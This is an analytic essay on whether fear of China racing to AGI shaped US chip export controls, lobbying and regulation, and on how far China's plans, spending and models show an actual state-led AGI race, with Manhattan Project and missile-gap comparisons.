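In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. According to the Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, officials began in 2021 and 2022 by worrying about the misuse of advanced AI in general, then came to focus on China, which might misuse it and might also gain "unspecified advantages" by reaching AGI first. They wanted to help American companies pursue AGI while slowing China down. In The Wire China, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke more cautiously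 describe the export policy as "reportedly motivated in part" by the goal of an AGI lead.

The dates give reason to doubt that fear of China reaching AGI first drove the controls. They came a month before ChatGPT, and Transformer reports that key members of the administration became increasingly concerned about AGI after ChatGPT's release. A few people had thought about it earlier. WIRED traced the main work on the controls to officials who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office, including Matheny, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan. It seems likely that some of the controls' designers had AGI in mind, while many supporters wanted to hold back China's army and industry, a goal that could have led them to approve the same rules without considering AGI.

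Fear of Chinese AGI became more prominent in the Biden administration's last two years. According to Transformer, three ideas became popular in policy circles: AGI was imminent, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever built it first would gain a decisive strategic advantage. Axios reported in January 2025 that its background conversations with Biden's senior aides all "came back to China". The administration also introduced a "diffusion rule" that limited access to American AI technology for countries around the world. It would have had less reason to control chips in so many places if it had feared only China's current army.

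Alongside its restrictions, the Biden administration meant to clear the way for American companies to build more infrastructure and for the government to adopt AI widely, as the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, points out. Biden and Trump differed much less on building infrastructure at home than on exports and regulation.

### A Manhattan Project for AGI

Two essays published in 2024 gave reasons for the United States to seek a lead in AGI. Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed an "entente" in which allied democracies would scale up AI quickly and restrict their rivals' access to chips. Authoritarian countries could then become democracies and share in the economic benefits, or face a superior military equipped with AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Situational Awareness* that "the free world's very survival is at stake" and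 called for a trillion-dollar build-up of computing and energy. Soon afterwards he started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres and now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion.

That November, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made it its top recommendation that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire AGI. Altman had said in 2017 that China had such a project. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI".

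Lovely searched the commission's report for evidence of this. The report has 793 pages and 344 endnotes but mentions AGI only a handful of times, always in the passages that recommend racing to build it. Helberg had not replied to Lovely's request for comment by the time he published. Lovely also found basic mistakes, such as references to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed. The commission's definition of AGI was confused too, since it required systems to be "as good as or better than" humans and to surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. Lovely compares the episode to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. The Soviet Union turned out to have four, while the United States had dozens.

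Helberg stated as a fact that China was racing, and a report of nearly 800 pages should have contained some support for that. Lovely's criticism of the report would apply even if China were racing, and he does not claim to have shown that it isn't. The commissioners could have made a serious, if debatable, argument that AGI would be so powerful that the United States should build it first even without knowing China's plans.

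### The same rival and the opposite policy

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day. David Sacks, then in charge of AI policy at the White House, said R1 showed that the race was very competitive and that Trump had been right to revoke an order that "hamstrung" American companies.

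But several of Trump's officials did not think the race was to AGI. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". For Sacks, winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". Phenomenal World (2025) explains that this stack consists of chips, data storage and foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that others build products on. It describes exporting the stack worldwide as the administration's new priority.

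The AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by describing the United States as in a race for "global dominance" in AI, which it aims to achieve through wide adoption of American technology. It also proposes removing regulatory barriers, approving data centres faster, discouraging state AI laws and speeding up government purchasing. The plan's goal is economic and military power in general, and AGI is at most a part of that.

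Someone who believes that AGI is close and will let its owner dominate everyone else should want to keep advanced chips out of China, because each chip brings China closer to dominance and the lost sales matter little by comparison. If AGI is distant or would not be decisive, the contest looks more like one between operating systems, in which the winner is whoever persuades the most people to build on its products. Refusing to sell chips then gives customers a reason to find a Chinese supplier, or gives China a reason to make its own. Sacks therefore argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips.

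Executives had the same argument at an event in September 2025, when the administration was planning to let Nvidia and AMD sell chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue. Amodei said the sales were "mortgaging our future as a country", according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025). Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, agreed that the United States should control exports of its most advanced chips but saw an opportunity in spreading American technology abroad. Fear alone doesn't easily explain the 15% share, which would be poor compensation if the government believed that these chips could let China dominate the United States.

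### Arguing against regulation

In 2024 the California legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to test powerful AI models for safety before releasing them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to oppose the bill because it would "let China take the lead on AI". Marc Andreessen, the firm's co-founder, says that policymakers who favour regulating AI change their position when he brings up China, and start to say that "we need to beat the Chinese". The journalist Shakeel Hashim, quoted with Andreessen in Responsible Statecraft, thinks that experienced lobbyists talk about China because "it works".

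Neither man offers strong evidence that it does. Andreessen is describing his own persuasiveness, and lobbyists may keep using an argument because their clients like to hear it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September, but his main stated objection was that the bill singled out the largest models without considering how risky their uses were. Opponents had also made economic arguments about innovation, so it is hard to estimate how much fear of China contributed to the bill's defeat.

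OpenAI used the argument much more broadly in March 2025, when the White House asked for suggestions for the AI Action Plan. According to Transformer, OpenAI's submission mentions China more than 30 times and invokes it in every policy proposal. OpenAI cited competition with China as a reason to build data centres faster, increase government use of AI and relax copyright restrictions on training data. It warned of a Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", as Abiri reports, and argued that US state AI laws could weaken competitiveness and national security.

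Google also wanted federal law to override state laws on the most advanced models, citing national security. Anthropic supported the aim of strengthening "America's dominance" and asked the government to remove barriers to rapid AI deployment. Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the underlying idea that a country should give up safety oversight for speed, because it can impose rules from a position of strength once it has won.

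Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" and not to burden developers with European-style rules. That May, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Its supporters warned that the country would otherwise lose to China. The ban did not become law. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) recounts how Republican leaders twice failed to attach such a measure to bills that Congress had to pass. Trump then signed an order telling officials to propose a "minimally burdensome" national framework.

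Talk of China accompanied the repeal of Biden's order, but it did not persuade Congress to override the states. Abiri shows how often politicians cite the race to justify light regulation, but not how they would have voted without it. Some may have opposed regulation on principle anyway.

The argument then entered election campaigns. In August 2025, OpenAI's Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund to back candidates who favour AI. Its other stated purpose was to fight policies that would help China become the world leader in the technology. The fund raised more than $100 million.

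### Does talk of a race change voters' minds?

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, ran an early experiment on this, surveying 2,000 American adults through the polling firm YouGov in June 2018. Everyone first read that "leading analysts believe that an AI arms race is beginning" between the United States and China. One group then went straight to the questions, and each of the other three read a short news article:

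- One quoted a senior National Security Council official and argued that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China.
- One quoted Musk and warned that the arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war.
- One gave the same warning but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Respondents then said how much they agreed with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if that worsened the arms race. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some advantages.

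On average, respondents weakly agreed with both military investment and cooperation. The article about staying ahead had no significant effect, according to the results chapter, Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. Only the article with Musk's warning had one, reducing agreement with military investment by 27%. The chapter does not explain what this is a percentage of, so the figure does not show that 27% of the public changed sides. The chapter adds that people who read Musk's warning were more likely to see investment and cooperation as incompatible. But the correlation between the two answers was only −0.12 in that group, against −0.06 among people who read no article, according to Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C*.

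The Musk result is also less convincing because Hawking's article carried the same warning and had no significant effect. With three articles and two statements, the experiment made six comparisons. Even if none of the articles had influenced anyone, there would be roughly a one in four chance that at least one comparison would pass the usual 5% test.

A more basic limitation is that even the comparison group read that an arms race was beginning. The experiment therefore measured only the effect of a further message, not how race language affects people who had not already encountered it.

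At a 2025 conference, Zhang and Zu presented *International Competition and Technological Preferences*, a pilot study of 199 Americans. They described a technology, varied how advanced it was and which kind of country owned it, and asked whether the government should restrict or encourage its use. For an advanced technology, average support for encouraging its use was 3.5 if it was American, 2.9 if it came from a friendly country and 2.6 if it came from a competitor. The gap between American and competitor technology was nearly one standard deviation, though the sample was small. This suggests that people are wary of using a competitor's technology, but they could feel that way without wanting their own country to race.

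For the study *US-China tech decoupling increases willingness to share personal data in China*, researchers reminded randomly chosen Chinese internet users of the competition with the United States in AI, or of American sanctions on Chinese technology companies. Both reminders made people more willing to share their data with private companies. The effect was concentrated among men and people with a university education, and the researchers think nationalism probably explains it. Reminders of the race could also make Americans more forgiving towards their own AI companies, but a Chinese sample alone can't establish that.

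Opinion polls show that Americans care about beating China and also want regulation. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 adults by the research organisation RAND in March and April 2025. When asked how important it was for the United States to be "the world leader in AI development and use", 72% answered at least 6 out of 10, and the same share did so when asked how concerned they would be if China led. But 78% also gave at least 6 to the importance of safety monitoring and oversight for the most capable systems.

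These respondents also chose whom they would trust most to run increasingly capable AI. Those more worried about China were somewhat more likely to choose the US government or private firms. Their worry had an estimated effect of zero on whether they said oversight was unnecessary, though the estimate is imprecise because few people chose that answer. This result does not support the idea that frightened voters want to get rid of oversight.

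The Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a lower figure from June 2026, when 43% of 3,488 adults called American leadership in AI extremely or very important. This doesn't necessarily mean that interest has fallen since 2025, because a score of 6 out of 10 is a much weaker answer than "very important". Three times as many Americans said China was ahead as said the United States was, though many weren't sure. If believing the country is behind were enough to make voters want deregulation, demand for it should be strong.

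In several polls, the public has favored caution on AI. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes a Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters in April 2026, in which a majority preferred stricter AI rules even if these might let China take the lead. In a Change Research survey of 2,299 voters a year earlier, majorities supported both stricter rules at home and slowing China's development. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found a general preference for safety over innovation in seven countries, including China and the United States, but the researchers did not test whether hearing about a race changed people's answers.

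Sponsors and wording matter in these polls. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports a poll commissioned by a coalition of artists who want copyright protection from AI companies. By contrast, the conservative America's New Majority Project found that a plurality considered Chinese leadership in AI a greater risk to American safety than rapid AI development at home. It concluded that the threat of China "can soften support for restrictions", but only a minority of its own respondents favored rapid development.

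Toscano and Stone tested the case for speed without mentioning China. They surveyed almost 6,200 Americans, showing them quotations without the speakers' names. One was Sacks's statement that the country must do everything it can "to help our companies win", including by removing red tape. Among American voters, 35% agreed and 21% disagreed. No respondents saw a version that named China as the opponent, so the survey can't measure how much naming China adds to support.

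On the public evidence, lobbyists therefore have little reason to be confident that voters will accept weaker rules for the sake of the race. Talk of China may work better on officials. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer it is an "open secret" in Washington that adding the word China to a proposal gets it done.

### Do the people who warn about China believe it?

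The most detailed account of the lobbying, published in Transformer, comes from critics. It draws heavily on a forthcoming paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, Hashim and Coleman Snell, which traces how the industry used the race narrative to promote policies from export controls to military partnerships. The article gives many examples but does not count how often the same companies used other arguments. Its sources also overlap with those of other critics. Responsible Statecraft interviewed Hashim, who edits Transformer, and Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the article in The Wire China, so agreement among the three publications is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent investigations would be.

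The article also discloses that Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The foundation also funds the Tarbell Center, where the article's author is a resident journalist. It funded CSET and RAND, which the article credits with shaping the Biden administration's thinking, and a fellowship that placed AI specialists in Congress and federal agencies. It once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic. Its money has therefore supported people who promoted fear of Chinese AGI and people who attack that fear. CSET's own researchers, however, had warned that the arms race narrative "obscures more than it reveals".

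Trump's advisers have financial ties to the technology industry. Sacks has invested in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI. Michael Kratsios, another of Trump's senior technology officials, was a managing director at Scale AI, and Helberg, now an under secretary of state, advises Karp of Palantir. These ties give them reasons to favour the industry, but people already worried about China may also choose to work for companies that sell to the military.

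Fear of China can also be sincere without having much to do with AI. In their review of the literature on an "AI cold war", He and Heeks found that the idea comes largely from officials and commentators who see AI as key to national security and ideological competition. *Yellow Techno-Peril* argues that the rhetoric also reproduces much older European and American fears of being overrun or controlled by China. Someone influenced by those fears might easily believe in a Chinese AGI project, even on the evidence the 2024 commission offered.

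The chip controls are probably the best evidence that fear changed policy. They cost American companies sales, the chip industry has opposed them, and some of the officials behind them had worried about extreme risks long before the subject became popular. A real fear of China explains the controls better than lobbying does, though officials may have feared China's army as much as the prospect of Chinese AGI.

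Fear of China is a weaker explanation for OpenAI's positions on copyright and state regulation, because the company would want cheap training data and fewer state laws even if China had no AI industry. Nvidia and Anthropic draw opposite conclusions about chip exports from the same rivalry, and each conclusion suits the company's business. Nvidia sells chips, while Anthropic competes with Chinese models that need them. Amodei may be sincere, but a ban on chip sales to China costs Anthropic little, so his support for it is weaker evidence of his sincerity than a concession that hurt the company would be.

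## Is the feared rival really racing to AGI?

Jacob Helberg told Reuters in 2024 that China was racing towards AGI, but the commission he sat on offered almost no evidence for this. Better evidence exists, much of it in published Chinese government documents. Chinese companies might be pursuing AGI for their own reasons, as American companies do. In a state-led race, the Chinese government would be directing money, chips and researchers towards AGI as a national goal.

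### What Beijing's plans contain

In August 2025, China's cabinet, the State Council, set out its main AI policy in *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025). The policy, usually known as the AI+ Initiative, is mostly about getting people to use AI. It sets targets of more than 70% penetration for smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, and gives instructions on crop breeding, elder care and the carbon market. Transformer points out that it mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence.

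The omission is informative but not conclusive. The State Council also told officials to speed up work on very large computing clusters and to support research into new model architectures. Both measures would make sense whether the government quietly wanted AGI or just better factory software.

AGI does appear in the 15th Five-Year Plan, which Beijing released in March 2026 to set priorities until 2030. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls it the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. The mention takes up half a sentence. In Euclera's English translation, the government will encourage innovation in AI agents, robots and other technologies "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI".

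Chinese planners tend to set numerical targets for things they are determined to achieve. The same plan has targets of about 110 gigawatts of nuclear power and 500,000 new mobile base stations, but its passage on general AI has no date, budget or responsible agency. The planners also promise "unconventional measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs in a few critical technologies. Their examples include chips, machine tools and basic software, but not AI models.

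China's government work report for 2026, which lists tasks for the year, does not mention AGI. In DigiChina's *Technology in China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a forum of specialists hosted at Stanford, Johanna Costigan infers that Beijing thinks AGI is worth researching but not urgent enough for a one-year plan. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) describes the Five-Year Plan's tone on AI as "remarkably subdued". Martin Chorzempa, another contributor to the forum, would probably disagree. He counted 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in the previous one, and noted its military metaphors and talk of "fierce international competition". Both readings can be right if China's leaders are enthusiastic about AI but lukewarm about AGI.

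The plan's list of brain science projects also includes a promise to "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system". *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) similarly describes state-funded institutes looking for a route to AGI through AI with a physical body. Zhu Songchun, who runs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts that making language models ever larger will be enough. So the Chinese state does pay for some AGI research, though much of it seems to follow a different, cheaper path than the one American companies are taking.

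### A word with two meanings

The Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, translates more literally as "general-purpose artificial intelligence". Costigan notes that the Chinese term describes how widely people can use a system, whereas American definitions usually compare it with a human mind. So an official who promises to explore "general-purpose AI" may only mean software that works in both hospitals and steel mills.

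ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* argues that this reading was safe for the 2017 plan but doesn't fit the new one, which treats general AI separately from general-purpose large models. The two phrases presumably mean different things. The English translation supports this, since general AI comes last in a list of research directions, and the next sentence calls for developing "general-purpose large language models" alongside models for particular industries. ChinaTalk is probably right that "general AI" here means something more ambitious than a versatile chatbot. If so, the half-sentence does refer to AGI, but it comes with no deadline or funding.

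Chinese has a less ambiguous word for superintelligence, 超级人工智能. In January 2026, the Communist Party's newspaper, the People's Daily, used it in the headline of a conversation between a staff commentator and an AI safety researcher, *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (Peng and Zeng; 彭 and 曾, 2026). If a national plan set 超级人工智能 as a goal, the meaning would be much harder to dispute.

### Chips and money

Transformer argues that a serious state-led effort to build AGI in the American style would require the government to centralise computing power, and that Beijing has made no concerted move to do so. The Five-Year Plan does call for "nationwide integrated monitoring and scheduling of computing power", but Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China explains in the DigiChina forum that this network is meant to send work to data centres with spare capacity. Local governments had built many of them to meet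 targets, often without checking whether anyone needed them. Filling idle machines in different provinces doesn't give developers the huge number of chips working closely together that they want for training a frontier model.

The planners promised only "feasibility studies" for ultra-large computing clusters. A later plan from China's industry ministry goes further and includes clusters of 100,000 or more AI chips, according to *China plans to quadruple computing power for AI*. The ministry wants national AI computing capacity to reach 9,800 exaflops by 2030 (an exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second). Capacity stood at 2,185 exaflops at the end of June 2026, after growing 177% in a year. Reaching the target by the end of 2030 would take growth of only about 40% a year, a sharp slowdown that hardly looks like a crash programme. However, the target may be deliberately low. Jeremy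 Wallace says that Chinese plans for clean energy tend to "under promise, over deliver", and the same could be true of computing.

Chinese developers also spend far less than American ones. Zhipu, one of the best known, raised around $2 billion from private funding rounds and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. State money is more plentiful. *Evaluating China's AI ambitions under the 15th Five Year Plan* (Gruzer, 2026) describes a state-backed venture fund of 1 trillion yuan, but that fund also has to cover robotics and other emerging technologies.

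The low spending is weaker evidence than it looks, because American export controls limit what Chinese companies can buy. Kwan Yee Ng of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI told Transformer that betting everything on scale would make little sense for labs with fewer advanced chips and less capital. If that is the main reason for their restraint, a plentiful supply of chips could end it.

### The companies that do want AGI

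Several heads of Chinese AI companies, including Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek, have said that they want to build AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, went further in September 2025, saying that AGI is now a certainty and that artificial superintelligence is the ultimate goal (Jamestown Foundation, 2025). Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*. Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, "a very plain idea".

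These statements deserve the same scepticism as those of American executives, because talk of AGI helps sell things in China too. In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Qian describes an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai that jokes that the hype is all bubbles. But a laboratory that describes its next model as self-training is talking about a technical programme, and I see no good reason to assume Liang or Wu is less sincere than Altman.

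Chinese researchers do seem to have different expectations of AGI. To jacquesthibs, Chinese companies seem to have started taking AGI seriously but not superintelligence, though Wu is plainly an exception. ChinaTalk likewise reports that the scientists don't seem to picture self-improvement as a rapid explosion driven by software. Someone who expects AGI to arrive gradually can want it badly without believing that the first country to get it will rule the others.

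The Jamestown Foundation makes the best case that the Party is still pursuing AGI. It argues that under what Beijing calls the "new national system", the state builds computing centres, funds research and sets standards, and companies like Alibaba turn the results into products at scale. Observers who look for a single giant project are therefore looking for the wrong thing. Wu's ambition would then be part of the national strategy even if no minister had mentioned it.

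But this description would fit nearly any industry that Beijing supports, so it can't show that AGI is the aim. Two other contributors to the DigiChina forum give reasons to doubt that it is. Ben Murphy of CSET notes that the Five-Year Plan gives leading companies more freedom to choose technical approaches. Charles Sun of Yale observes that the state offers firms cheap electricity and an advantage in government purchasing rather than telling them to build particular models. These incentives mostly reward the use of Chinese chips.

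### How far behind are the Chinese models?

Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI varied in 2026. In May, Anthropic estimated that the best American systems were at least several months ahead. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence measured the performance gap at 6% in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%. But in late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind.

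A small percentage gap and a long delay can both be accurate. Suppose the best American model scores 90 on a test and the best Chinese model scores 87. If American models took seven months to climb from 87 to 90, the gap is both about 3% and seven months. Scores bunch together near the top of a test, where the remaining questions are hard, so the percentage can shrink while the delay stays the same. Comparisons of public models may also miss the strongest ones. Anthropic, for example, gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners that April.

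The delay in months is the better measure for anyone worried about an intelligence explosion, but it is weak evidence of China's aims. A company can stay seven months behind because it is trying to win and failing, or because it waits to see what works and then copies it cheaply.

### Anthropic's two versions of 2028

The fullest recent argument for fearing a Chinese lead is Anthropic's *2028* (2026), which describes two possible futures. In the first, the United States tightens its chip controls and stops Chinese laboratories from copying its models, and by 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the second, the United States does neither, and Chinese models stay only a few months behind. China then puts AI to use faster in its economy and army, sells cheap systems across the developing world, and breaks into more of other countries' infrastructure.

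Anthropic's introduction warns that China could overtake the United States, but in the second scenario China remains slightly behind. The harm comes from how close it is and how much better it uses the AI it has. This strengthens the argument in one respect, because it would hold even if the Chinese government had no interest in AGI.

The company gives two main reasons why strong AI would be especially dangerous in the Party's hands. The first is that authoritarian rulers have always needed large numbers of people to carry out surveillance and repression, and AI could free them from that dependence. The second is hacking, since Mythos Preview can find software flaws and combine them into attacks by itself. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Party would have had first use of it.

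Anthropic's own figures make a Chinese lead look unlikely, at least by 2028. The company cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It says that Chinese laboratories keep up by smuggling chips, by renting them in foreign data centres, and by "distillation", which here means using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect an American model's answers and train on them. Distillation helps a laboratory stay close behind a leader but is much less useful for getting ahead, because a laboratory in the lead has nobody to copy. Anthropic could answer that Chinese laboratories also use American models to speed up their own research, and that with enough American chips they could make their own discoveries.

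By November the export controls were working more as Anthropic wanted. Ahmed attributes the threat facing Chinese laboratories partly to these controls and a crackdown on distillation. Both measures would have benefited Anthropic commercially, but its estimates of computing power don't depend on its motives. Those estimates also tend to weaken the most alarming part of its case.

### Competing hard without aiming at AGI

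A country can compete hard in AI without trying to build AGI. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre count the pursuit of AGI as only one of five contests between the United States and China. Three of the others are to use AI in the armed forces and intelligence services, to spread it through the economy, and to supply the rest of the world with chips and software. The fifth is a "race to the bottom" in safety, which both countries should want to avoid. They think the American position is much less secure outside the contest over AGI.

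China would invest heavily in AI even if its government were sure that AGI was impossible, because it hopes that automation will make up for an ageing workforce. The country installs more industrial robots than any other. By March 2026, driverless taxis were running in more than 20 Chinese cities and had permission to operate commercially in only six American ones, although American companies began experimenting years earlier. Angela Huyue Zhang, who gives these figures in the DigiChina forum, credits Chinese regulators with changing the rules quickly.

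The Party's wish for control may also make it wary of AGI. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes officials who want AI in every part of the economy, provided they can monitor and steer it. A system that could outthink them might be hard to control. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote in The Wire China that it was unclear whether China's top leaders considered AGI desirable, and that most of their influential advisers doubted it was close.

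China could still take export markets or a military advantage from the United States without ever building AGI. But those are ordinary risks of competing with a capable country, and they don't support the claim that whoever comes second in a race to AGI will be permanently powerless. The more serious objection is that China could change its mind. The engineers, power stations and chip factories it uses for ordinary AI products could also serve an AGI project, so its restraint in 2026 is only a rough guide to what it will do in 2028.

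### Could American fear create the race?

If China changes course, American behaviour may be part of the reason. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society points out that Beijing wrote its previous Five-Year Plan before the American chip controls, and that the new one puts much more emphasis on security and on overcoming foreign bottlenecks. But Anthropic notes that Beijing began its largest programmes to develop a domestic chip industry years before the controls, so American policy seems to have made an existing ambition more urgent.

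American models may have had a similar effect. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a Chinese cybersecurity analyst wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted a Gatling gun. In July 2026, Reuters reported that Chinese regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. By then the United States had been restricting China's access to American technology for years, but Americans could easily take the report as a sign that China had something to hide.

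American talk of an AI race also weakens people in China who want caution. Samm Sacks was in Shanghai when the White House published its AI Action Plan in 2025. A Chinese participant at a meeting there said the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures. A proposal for an American Manhattan Project could only weaken their position further.

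Chinese officials have also begun to discuss the intelligence explosion. In November 2026 the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published Qing Yuan's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青原, 2026), which warned that during such an explosion AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment considers this the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Qing Yuan also complains that "certain countries" treat AI as a security issue and keep imposing export controls.

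I find this article harder to interpret than the plans. Leaders who believe that an intelligence explosion could kill everyone have a strong reason to cooperate, and Qing Yuan does call for cooperation. But the same belief helped to persuade some Americans that they had to reach superintelligence first. Trump and Xi did at least agree in September to a dialogue on "super intelligence" and a channel for reporting incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

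### The German bomb

Advocates of racing mention the Manhattan Project more than any other precedent, and it began with a misjudged rival. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. The following August, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that the discovery might lead to extremely powerful bombs, and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over. The fear was reasonable, because Germany had excellent physicists, a uranium project, and a government that would have used the weapon.

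In 1942 German officials concluded that an atomic bomb would probably come too late to affect the war, and they kept the work small. That same year the US Army took charge of the American effort, which eventually cost about $2 billion. The Germans spent around 8 million Reichsmarks, or some $2 million. American scientists thought they might be losing the race, but their country outspent Germany by roughly a thousand to one.

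The Americans learned that Germany was not close to building a bomb in November 1944, eight months before the first atomic test, when an intelligence team called Alsos captured German scientists' papers in Strasbourg. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had joined the project because he feared a German bomb, left Los Alamos around the end of the year. Hardly anyone followed him. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, testified in 1954 that within about two weeks of taking charge he had regarded Russia as the enemy. If he remembered correctly, his focus had shifted from Germany to Russia long before the Strasbourg papers were found.

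The project then helped create a real competitor. The Soviet Union had only a modest programme during the war. Stalin made it an urgent national priority in August 1945, after the destruction of Hiroshima, and the Soviets tested a bomb four years later. He would probably have wanted one eventually anyway, but the American success showed him that a bomb was possible and gave him a reason to hurry.

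The comparison with AI is imperfect in several ways. American scientists in 1942 could see almost nothing of their rival's work, whereas anyone can download and test many Chinese models. The results are less reassuring than what Alsos found, because the Chinese are months behind, while the Germans were hopelessly behind. The United States was also already at war with Germany in 1942, so wrongly believing that Hitler had no bomb project could have been catastrophic. Wrongly believing that China is not racing to AGI would leave more time to correct the mistake, because the two countries are at peace, unless the intelligence explosion is very fast.

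### The missile gap

American estimates of Soviet missiles went wrong in a different way. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, analysts made guesses about how many long-range missiles it could build. People soon repeated these guesses in newspapers and speeches as predictions of how many it would build. In August 1958 the columnist Joseph Alsop forecast 500 Soviet missiles against 30 American ones by 1960, and 2,000 against 130 by 1963. John F. Kennedy campaigned on this predicted gap in the 1960 election.

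Satellite photographs, which began to arrive in August 1960, showed very few Soviet launch sites. By September 1961 American intelligence had cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, which was still too high. Lovely's figures in the previous section show that the gap was in America's favour.

People on both sides had reasons to encourage the mistake. The US Air Force, which would operate most of the new American missiles, gave higher estimates of Soviet missile numbers than the Army and Navy. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages because he wanted Americans to believe it. Statements from China need similar care, since a state newspaper that announces a gap of only 3%, or an executive who promises investors superintelligence, may be exaggerating for much the same reason.

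Within months of taking office, Kennedy's government learned that the Soviet Union was far behind in missiles, but it kept building and eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union built enough to overtake the American total by around 1970. Alsop had been wrong about the early 1960s, but the large Soviet missile force he predicted did eventually exist, partly because of the American build-up.

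AI differs from missiles in ways that make misjudging a rival both easier and harder. Satellites help much less with AI than they did with missiles, as Kreps pointed out. But Chinese developers publish much of their work and sell their models abroad, while the Soviet rocket forces did neither. The consequences of a gap may also differ. A country with 30 missiles could still deter one with 500, but people who believe in an intelligence explosion doubt that a country with weaker AI could deter anyone.

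### What a state-led race would look like

The easiest sign to spot would be a change in official wording. AGI currently takes up half a sentence in a five-year plan. If it appeared in the annual work report with a deadline and a budget, or if Xi said China had to build superintelligence first, it would be reasonable to conclude that policy had changed. But Beijing might prefer to keep such a decision quiet, so continued silence would be weaker evidence than an announcement.

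Secrecy would be another sign. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on fission, guessed that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. If China's best AI researchers stopped publishing and travelling, and its leading laboratories stopped releasing their models, observers might draw a similar conclusion. They could be wrong, though. Anthropic already sees Chinese laboratories keeping their best models to themselves, but a company may do that simply so it can charge for them, and regulators may restrict a model because it is good at hacking.

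How China allocates money and chips would be stronger evidence of a race to AGI. Its planned clusters of 100,000 chips could serve millions of ordinary customers, so building them would show little by itself. It would mean much more if the government gave one of them to a single laboratory, moved the best researchers there from rival companies, and covered losses that no private investor would accept. Chips are scarce in China, and every chip used to train a frontier model is unavailable to the factories and hospitals that the AI+ Initiative is supposed to transform. If the government began to miss its own adoption targets in order to supply chips for a training run, that would show it had come to value AGI more than the goals it now puts first.

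## Why might fear of a rival lead a developer to take more risk?

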